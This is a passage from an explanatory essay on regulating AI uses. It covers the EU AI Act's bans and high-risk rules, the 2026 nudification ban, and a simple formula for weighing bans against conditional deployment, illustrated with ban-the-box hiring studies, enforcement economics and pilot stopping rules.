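| Predicting that a person will offend, from profiling alone | Banned |
| Predicting for the police who will be a victim of crime | High-risk |
| Forecasting which streets will have crime | Usually neither |
| Reading job applicants' emotions from video | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
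| Ranking job applicants by their CVs | High-risk |
| Lie detection by police or border officials | High-risk |
| Scanning a crowd live for the police | Banned, with three exceptions |
| Searching a database of faces after a crime | High-risk |

The ban on predicting offences covers predictions based solely on profiling a person or assessing their personality. The Act's preamble gives nationality, debts and type of car as examples of characteristics that should not be the basis for such a prediction. The ban does not cover software that helps people assess someone's part in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime.

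Chicago's lists would be hard to classify. The first list, of likely murder victims, would probably count as high-risk. Police could argue that the later versions do too, because they drew on arrests, which are records of conduct, and the high-risk category includes software that assesses past criminal behaviour. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the prohibited practices, which do not bind the courts, generally place forecasts about locations, such as PredPol's, outside the ban because these do not assess individuals.

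The ban on inferring emotions applies in workplaces and schools. The Act's preamble justifies it on the grounds that emotion recognition is unreliable and that employers and schools have power over the people they assess. The Commission's guidelines extend the ban to job applicants but limit it to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or voice, so it doesn't cover software that infers a worker's mood from emails. A call centre may also use software that detects anger in customers' voices, but not on its own staff. The safety exception is narrow under the guidelines, and employers cannot use it to monitor staff for burnout.

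The third ban stops police from identifying people live in public places by their faces or other biometric data. The exceptions cover three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of crimes such as abduction, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

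The exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law allowing them, and those countries can set stricter rules. A court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start first but must ask for approval within 24 hours. Police could not use the exceptions to look for ordinary shoplifters.

Searches of recorded images come under the high-risk rules instead. Police may not take action that has an adverse legal effect on a person based on the search result alone. This is close to the condition Detroit accepted after the arrest of Robert Williams, although the Act does not specifically address line-ups.

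### One lie detector, two rules

Suppose a company sells software that looks for nervousness in a person's face and voice and reports whether they are lying. An employer that used it on job applicants would probably break the ban on inferring emotions. A border guard could use the same software on travellers, because the high-risk list includes "polygraphs or similar tools" for police and for migration and border control. The list covers such tools only where other EU or national law permits them.

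The software is equally unreliable in both places. The 1988 American law separated screening from tests about a specific incident, a distinction that affects a polygraph's accuracy. The AI Act distinguishes by institution, which has no effect on accuracy. The imbalance of power does not justify the difference either, because an asylum seeker has at least as much to lose as a job applicant.

The best defence of the rule is that its conditions could have the same effect as a ban. If regulators enforce the accuracy requirement strictly, a lie detector that performs like iBorderCtrl should fail it. People can also challenge police and border decisions in court, while a rejected applicant rarely learns why. Both points depend on enforcement, which was weak in many of the earlier cases.

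Another gap in the ban is that it refers to emotions, so a vendor could claim that its product is exempt because it detects deceit directly. That argument would be weak for software that relies on signs of fear, but a court might accept it for a different technique. The 1988 Act avoids this gap because it defines a lie detector by its purpose.

### The ban on nudification apps

A nudification app uses AI to turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude or sexual image. In early 2026 Elon Musk's chatbot Grok made such images of people who had not consented. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) described the reaction as "global outrage". In March members of the European Parliament proposed a ban, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The ban became law in July as part of an amendment to the AI Act.

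Milder measures had clear limits. Grok's owner first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers and then announced blocks on edits that undress real people, but Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still obtained sexualised images. The developers of nudification apps have no reason to add filters, since the images are what they sell. Takedown rules help only after someone has made and shared an image. An American law requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request, but the victim has to find the images first, and others may have saved copies.

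The new ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers realistic images, video and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or depict the person in sexual activity. It exempts material made with the person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A parallel ban on material showing child sexual abuse has no such exemption. Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

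Almost any capable image generator could produce these pictures, so lawmakers had to decide how to treat general-purpose products. Companies may not sell a system meant for this purpose, or one without reasonable safety measures against it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* adds that the rule on safety measures applies where such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. The measures could include safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Dedicated apps are therefore banned, while general image generators are allowed on the condition that they have reasonable safeguards, with the same penalty for failing to meet that condition as for breaking a ban.

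The case for banning dedicated apps is strong because their purpose is to cause harm. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* that they affect "real people, overwhelmingly women" and exist to humiliate them. Making such an app more accurate would make it more harmful, so there is no need to test whether refinement could make it acceptable. An honest user loses little from a ban, since an image made with consent is legal.

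The main objection to the ban is that it may be hard to enforce. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU the day after the ban took effect. One day is too soon to judge a law, but operators outside Europe who hide their identity may never pay a fine. The ban may work better against companies with offices and customers in the EU, such as Grok's owner. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of European digital rights groups, also criticised the new prohibitions. Regulators also have to decide what counts as a reasonable safety measure. If they are too strict, companies may block lawful images, but if they are too lenient, users will get round the filters as they did with Grok.

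### Bans before conditions

The amendment that banned nudification also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for listed uses, such as hiring and policing, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Meanwhile, the list of prohibited practices grew from eight to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes.

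Lawmakers wanted more time to prepare the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Their concern is reasonable, because requirements that nobody knows how to meet could produce paperwork like New York's hiring audits. But lawmakers chose fixed dates over the Commission's proposal to link the start date to the standards, so companies will have to comply in December 2027 even if the standards are late.

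Until then, the exact scope of each prohibition matters more than legislators intended. An employer that reads applicants' emotions from video faces the largest fines in the Act, while one that ranks the same applicants by their CVs does not yet have any of the high-risk duties. Border officials could buy a lie detector whose provider does not have to meet the Act's accuracy requirement. Data protection and discrimination law still apply in all three cases, but they also applied when Amsterdam built its fraud model.

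Regulators can enforce a ban once the law defines the forbidden use and sets a penalty, while conditions also need standards, trained assessors and records to inspect. A ban may therefore take effect years before conditions do, even when conditions would suit the harm better.

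## How to compare a ban with conditional deployment

The AI Act sorts uses into forbidden and high-risk ones, but it has no test for when conditions would be enough. Lawmakers who want such a test have to look at how a ban and a set of conditions would each work in practice. A fair comparison counts the people who would break either rule, the cost of catching them, and whatever organisations would use in place of a banned system. Supporters of each option tend to assume that everyone would comply with it.

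### A formula and an invented example

The comparison needs six quantities. The values are averages per deployment, meaning one organisation's use of the system. A value of zero represents the case where nobody uses the system or anything in its place.

- c is the share of deployments that meet the conditions.
- G is the value of a deployment that meets them.
- H is the value of a deployment that does not, usually a negative number.
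- K is the cost of enforcing the conditions.
- e is the share of deployments that continue despite a ban.
- S is the value of the substitute.

Under conditions, the average deployment is worth cG + (1 − c)H − K. Under a ban, the share e carries on illegally and does the harm H, while the rest switch to the substitute. Conditions are the better policy when:

cG + (1 − c)H − K > eH + (1 − e)S

The numbers in this example are invented. Let G = 10, H = −30, K = 1, e = 0.1 and S = 0. Conditional deployment is then worth 40c − 31, where c is the share of deployments that comply, and a ban is worth −3, so conditional deployment is better only if more than 70% of deployments comply. If the substitute also does harm, with S = −5, the ban is worth −7.5 and the threshold falls to about 59%.

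The table starts from the first example and changes one number at a time.

| Change | Compliance needed for conditions to win |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| The substitute is harmful (S = −5) | 59% |
| The substitute is useful (S = 5) | 81% |
| Half of all users evade the ban (e = 0.5) | 40% |
| Enforcing the conditions costs more (K = 5) | 80% |
| Breaches do twice the harm (H = −60) | 79% |
| Good deployments are worth three times as much (G = 30) | 47% |

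Conditional deployment can be better than a ban and still do net harm. At 75% compliance, it is worth −1, compared with −3 for the ban. People would be better off if nobody used the system, but neither policy can achieve that because some users break the rules under both.

Officials can estimate c by inspecting a random sample of deployments under a similar rule. They should not infer it from the text of the rule, since few employers posted the audits that New York City's hiring law calls for. Small samples leave a lot of doubt. If inspectors check 50 deployments and 40 comply, the true share could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. Estimates of e are usually too low, because most evasion goes unrecorded. For example, police in cities with facial recognition bans have obtained searches from other forces, and there may be more of these searches than the known ones.

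A ban also costs something to enforce, so K is the extra cost of enforcing conditions. Some of those who evade a ban may use the system carefully, in which case H is higher than the harm they do. The formula assumes the same number of organisations under either policy, but official approval may attract new users, as licensing may have done for the polygraph. If the average deployment does harm and approval doubles the number of users, the total harm also doubles.

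### When the substitute is worse: criminal records

The value of the substitute is the easiest quantity to forget. Economists have studied it closely in the case of American "ban the box" laws, which forbid employers to put a box on job application forms for applicants to tick if they have a criminal conviction. Employers may still check records later in the process. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, cite a 2021 count of 37 states and 150 cities and counties with some form of the law. Only 15 of the states covered private employers.

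Supporters of the laws hoped that people with records would get interviews. They also expected the laws to help Black men, who are more likely than other men to have a conviction. Critics expected employers who could not see records to guess who had one based on race. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by the average of their group.

Agan and Starr (2018) tested the critics' prediction in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place's law took effect in 2015. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctly Black name and one with a distinctly white name, and randomly varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction. They measured how much the racial gap changed at companies that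 removed the box, then subtracted the change at the many companies that had never asked about convictions, whose forms the law did not affect. This removes any general shift in how employers treated Black applicants during the same months.

Employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back applicants without a record than applicants with one. At companies with a box on the application asking about records, white applicants received 107 callbacks for every 100 that similar Black applicants received. After the companies removed the box, white applicants received 143 for every 100. White men with records gained the most, while Black men without records lost. Agan and Starr think employers were relying on exaggerated beliefs about how much conviction rates differ by race.

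The experiment could not show who got jobs, because fictitious applicants cannot attend interviews. *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2020) used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, to compare places that adopted the laws at different times between 2004 and 2014. Among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the laws reduced the chance of having a job by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. The estimated reduction for Hispanic men was 2.3 points, but the evidence for it was weaker. The effects were larger when unemployment was high. This fits the explanation that employers were avoiding whole groups, which they can do only if they have plenty of other applicants.

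Later work has cast doubt on the employment result. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) corrected errors in how the earlier study coded the laws. After the corrections, the Current Population Survey still showed a similar fall in employment, but the much larger American Community Survey showed no effect. Kaestner and Wang extended the period to 2019, when many more laws covered private employers. They found a fall of three to four points for young Black men up to 2014, a rise of two points after that, and no significant effect overall. The early fall came largely from laws that covered only state government jobs, and they thought it was implausibly large given how few jobs those laws covered.

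The newest study, Karim's *Testing Common Causality of Covariates* (2026), looked only at laws for private employers. It found higher wages among people who had jobs and a small fall in private-sector employment, with little sign that either effect was concentrated in any racial group. Emsellem and Avery's *Racial Profiling in Hiring* (2016), written for the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group that supported the laws, argued that repealing them would eliminate job opportunities they had created for people with criminal records.

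The experiment is good evidence that employers replaced the box with guesses about race when deciding whom to call. It is much less certain that Black men lost jobs as a result, and one reason may be that many employers ignored the laws. Kaestner and Wang cite a finding that 21% of businesses in the Minneapolis–St Paul area still had the question on their forms in 2016, which gives a measured value of e for one ban. Using that value in the invented example would lower the threshold from 70% to 62%.

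The ban hid accurate information about each applicant, so employers relied on cruder information instead. Doleac and Hansen cite a study with a similar result, in which Black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests, apparently because applicants who did not use drugs could prove it. EconoFact, a website that explains economic research, reports that employers became less likely to hire Black applicants when laws stopped them from checking credit histories.

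The risk that a ban will backfire depends on how much accurate information the banned system provided. Polygraph screening gave employers little, so they lost little by giving it up. A ban on a fairly accurate hiring test could do more damage if recruiters relied on applicants' names or universities instead.

### What the formula leaves out

An average can hide who gains and who loses. A lawmaker who averaged the gains of white applicants with criminal records and the losses of Black applicants without them might conclude that removing the criminal-record box from job applications changed nothing. Officials can calculate gains and losses separately for each group, and check whether the people who benefit from a system are the ones who suffer its errors. When a benefits office uses a fraud model, for example, the office keeps the savings, while honest claimants who are wrongly flagged face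 investigations.

Some rights should not be traded against benefits. Under the formula, a city could identify everyone at a protest if its cameras caught enough thieves. A legislature that regards anonymity at a protest as such a right should ban that use first and apply the formula only to the remaining uses. People will disagree about which rights to exempt from weighing. The Dutch judges who ruled on SyRI, for instance, weighed private life against the fight against fraud.

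The six numbers are also uncertain, so officials should try high and low values for each. Suppose H could be anything from −15 to −60 in the example. The threshold then lies between 58% and 79%. If 85% of operators would comply, conditional deployment is better for any H in that range, and if 50% would, the ban is better. Measuring the harm more precisely before deciding is worthwhile only if the expected compliance rate falls between 58% and 79%.

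### Which rule is easier to enforce

Economists usually prefer a tax on a harmful activity to a limit or ban, because a tax lets the most valuable uses continue. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* that a limit or ban can be better because it is easier to enforce. In their example, if the state bans Sunday liquor sales, an inspector only has to drive past the shop, and any passer-by can report a breach. If the state taxes Sunday sales more heavily instead, the owner can record them as Saturday's, and the inspector has to study the accounts.

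Suppose an inspector gains 10 from proving a violation, through a bonus or promotion, and building a case costs 6. Under a ban the breach is obvious, so the inspector builds the case. Under a tax the inspector must first spend another 7 to find out whether the owner paid, and the total of 13 exceeds the reward. Nobody investigates, so the tax has no effect. Glaeser and Shleifer show that a ban is then the better policy even though it stops some worthwhile activity, provided the unregulated activity does more harm than good overall.

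Conditions on an AI system resemble the tax, because a breach is usually hidden in test results and records. Breaches of a ban are easier to spot only when people can see the forbidden use. An employee knows when an examiner has attached them to a polygraph, and a parent can see a chatbot toy on a shelf. But a job applicant cannot see whether software ranked their CV, and a pedestrian cannot tell whether a camera recognises faces. In those cases an inspector has to check the records under either policy, although the inspector's question is still simpler under a ban.

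*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares precise rules, whose details lawmakers decide beforehand, with general standards such as "drive with reasonable care", whose details a court decides afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to follow and apply because people have to work out what they mean each time. A precise rule is worth the extra work when the same situation comes up thousands of times, as it does in hiring.

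This argument favours precise rules, whether they are bans or conditions. Virginia's 98% requirement for facial recognition is a precise condition, while the EU's ban on image generators without reasonable safety measures against nudification contains a vague standard. Precise rules also restrict some harmless cases and miss some harmful ones. The Virginia figure, for example, does not account for false matches.

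### Waiting, and the risks of waiting

If a decision cannot be undone and better information is coming, it can be better to wait. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about developing wild land in 1974, and Fisher and Hanemann restated it in *Quasi-Option Value* (1985).

Suppose any harm from a national database of faces would be permanent, because once built it will leak or spread to other agencies and nobody can recall it. The database brings a benefit of 2 in the first year. After that, it is worth 10 with a probability of 60% or −10 with a probability of 40%, and a study due within the year will show which. A government that builds it now can expect 2 + 6 − 4 = 4. A government that waits for the study gives up the first-year benefit but builds only if the result is favourable, so it can expect 0.6 × 10 = 6.

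Building now is sometimes better than waiting. If the first-year benefit were 5, building now would be worth 7, more than waiting. Fisher and Hanemann stress that irreversibility lowers the expected benefit of going ahead but does not rule it out. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that delaying achieves nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, so a government gains little by pausing a technology without arranging a study of it.

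The case for waiting weakens when people can learn only by using the system. In Fisher and Hanemann's example of offshore oil, a company has to drill to find out whether a site contains oil, but biologists can study the likely environmental damage without drilling. AI systems vary in the same way. Federal testers measured the accuracy of facial recognition year after year without help from San Francisco's police, so the city could learn while its ban was in force. Amsterdam had to try its fraud model on real applicants to learn that the model's bias had reversed. Even where use is necessary, people may learn almost as much from a small amount of it as from a large amount.

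Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues against the idea that regulators should stop any activity until its promoters prove it safe. He quotes the Wingspread Declaration, which environmentalists issued in 1998 to put the burden of proof on an activity's proponent. He argues that this strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all" because every choice carries risks, including doing nothing. A regulator who blocks a drug for fear of side effects exposes patients to the disease. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they feel losses from something new more sharply than forgone benefits, and because they look at one problem at a time.

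Sunstein's objection to the precautionary principle is strong against anyone who leaves the substitute, S, out of the comparison. A hospital that refuses a sepsis alarm still has patients with sepsis. But a regulator who has compared the system with its substitute may still find the substitute safer, so the objection does not count against bans in particular. It also does not rule out putting the burden of proof on the operator of a specific, dangerous use, because the paralysis he describes comes from demanding proof of safety for every option at once. Sunstein accepts that the principle may push governments to deal with risks they have neglected.

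### Do bans go out of date?

Critics say that a ban locks in the judgment lawmakers made when they passed it. San Francisco's ordinance on facial recognition has no end date, although the software has improved greatly since 2019. This is a real drawback, and it is worse when people can learn about an application only by using it, because a ban then prevents them from gathering the evidence that might justify lifting it.

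Virginia allowed police to use facial recognition within a year of stopping them, and New Orleans reversed its ban in under two years. Whether a ban stays justified depends partly on the reason for it. A ban based on a system's poor test score may be out of date after the next release. The 1988 polygraph ban has lasted better because no known bodily response is unique to lying, and software updates have not changed that. Conditions can also go out of date, especially when lawmakers write a particular test or technology into them.

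A newer objection is that general-purpose models make it hard to ban a use. An employer can paste an interview transcript into an ordinary chatbot and ask whether the applicant seems honest. Evasion will probably rise, because the employer never bought a lie detector and an inspector has no purchase record to find. In the invented example, if evasion (e) rises from 0.1 to 0.4, conditional deployment needs only 48% compliance to match a ban, down from 70%.

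But c would also fall, because a manager who consults a chatbot informally is unlikely to commission an audit of it. If compliance dropped from 80% to 45%, the ban would still be slightly better. Lawmakers can limit the damage by defining the ban by what the user does rather than by the product, as Congress did when it defined a lie detector by its purpose. They can also place duties on the model's provider, as the EU did for nudification. Neither step will catch every manager who uses a chatbot this way, though a rejected applicant who sues may be able to obtain the chat record.

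### Options in between

A ban by purpose forbids some uses of a system and allows others, as the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 did for the polygraph. It works only if the operator can keep the allowed uses separate from the forbidden ones, which Chicago's police failed to do with their list of likely murder victims. A separate office that held the scores and logged every request for them would have separated the uses more reliably than an instruction to officers.

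A moratorium with stated exit conditions suits a system that researchers can study without deploying it. If the moratorium has only an end date, lawmakers know when to review it but not what evidence would justify lifting it. A moratorium on facial recognition could end when an independent laboratory finds that the false match rate stays below a stated limit for every demographic group, on images as poor as those police have. The government should also pay for the test, or the moratorium may continue only because nobody has produced the evidence.

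A staged pilot suits a system that people can understand only by using it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, compares immediate full deployment, a pilot and waiting. If uncertainty rises but the average outcome stays the same, piloting and waiting become more valuable because the firm can drop a failure and keep a success, while the value of immediate deployment does not change. The model includes only the firm's own gains, so a public pilot also needs a limit on harm to the people in it. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) makes a related case for caps on a technology that adjust as people learn about its dangers. Utah's prescribing pilots, which relax doctors' review in steps, apply a similar idea to a single use.

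A pilot also needs a stopping rule, written before the first case. For example, a regulator might end a pilot if the system makes ten or more serious errors in 500 cases.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance that the rule stops the pilot |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 2% | 54% |
| 4% | Over 99% |

The rule rarely stops a system with few errors and almost always stops one with many, but it stops a system with a 2% error rate only slightly more than half the time. A regulator who needs to distinguish 1% from 2% needs a larger pilot. Without such a rule, the people who built the system will usually find a reason to ask for more time, as some of Amsterdam's team did, and nobody can tell whether they should get it.

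When a ban expires, the use becomes legal unless lawmakers act, whereas an operator whose permission expires has to stop. The Detroit settlement on facial recognition shows the danger of letting safeguards expire before the permission does, because after mid-2028 the city can drop the conditions and keep the software. It is safer to end the permission and its conditions on the same day.

Each option also settles who has to prove what.

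| Option | Who should carry the burden of proof |
|---|---|
| Ban | The government, that the harm is serious and conditions would not control it. Afterwards, anyone who wants an exception |
| Conditional deployment | The operator, before use and at regular intervals, that it meets the conditions |
| Ban by purpose | The government, for the forbidden purpose. The operator, that it has kept to the permitted ones |
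| Moratorium with exit conditions | Those who want to use the system, that the exit conditions hold, with an independent body running the test |
| Staged pilot | The operator, at each stage, that the system is good enough to continue. The regulator has to show only that errors reached the limit, not what caused them |
| Expiry date | Whoever wants the ban or permission to continue |

The operator should carry most of the burden of proof while a system is running, because it holds the data and gains from the use. When a use is legal without conditions, the burden falls on the people harmed, who usually have neither the records nor the money to prove their case. But a heavy burden favors large vendors, which can afford studies that a small clinic or a university team cannot. Regulators can reduce this advantage by asking for less evidence when errors are easy to correct.

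The government should assess the substitute for the AI application itself. The operator has an incentive to make the substitute look bad and campaigners for a ban have an incentive to make it look good, so neither can be expected to describe it fairly.
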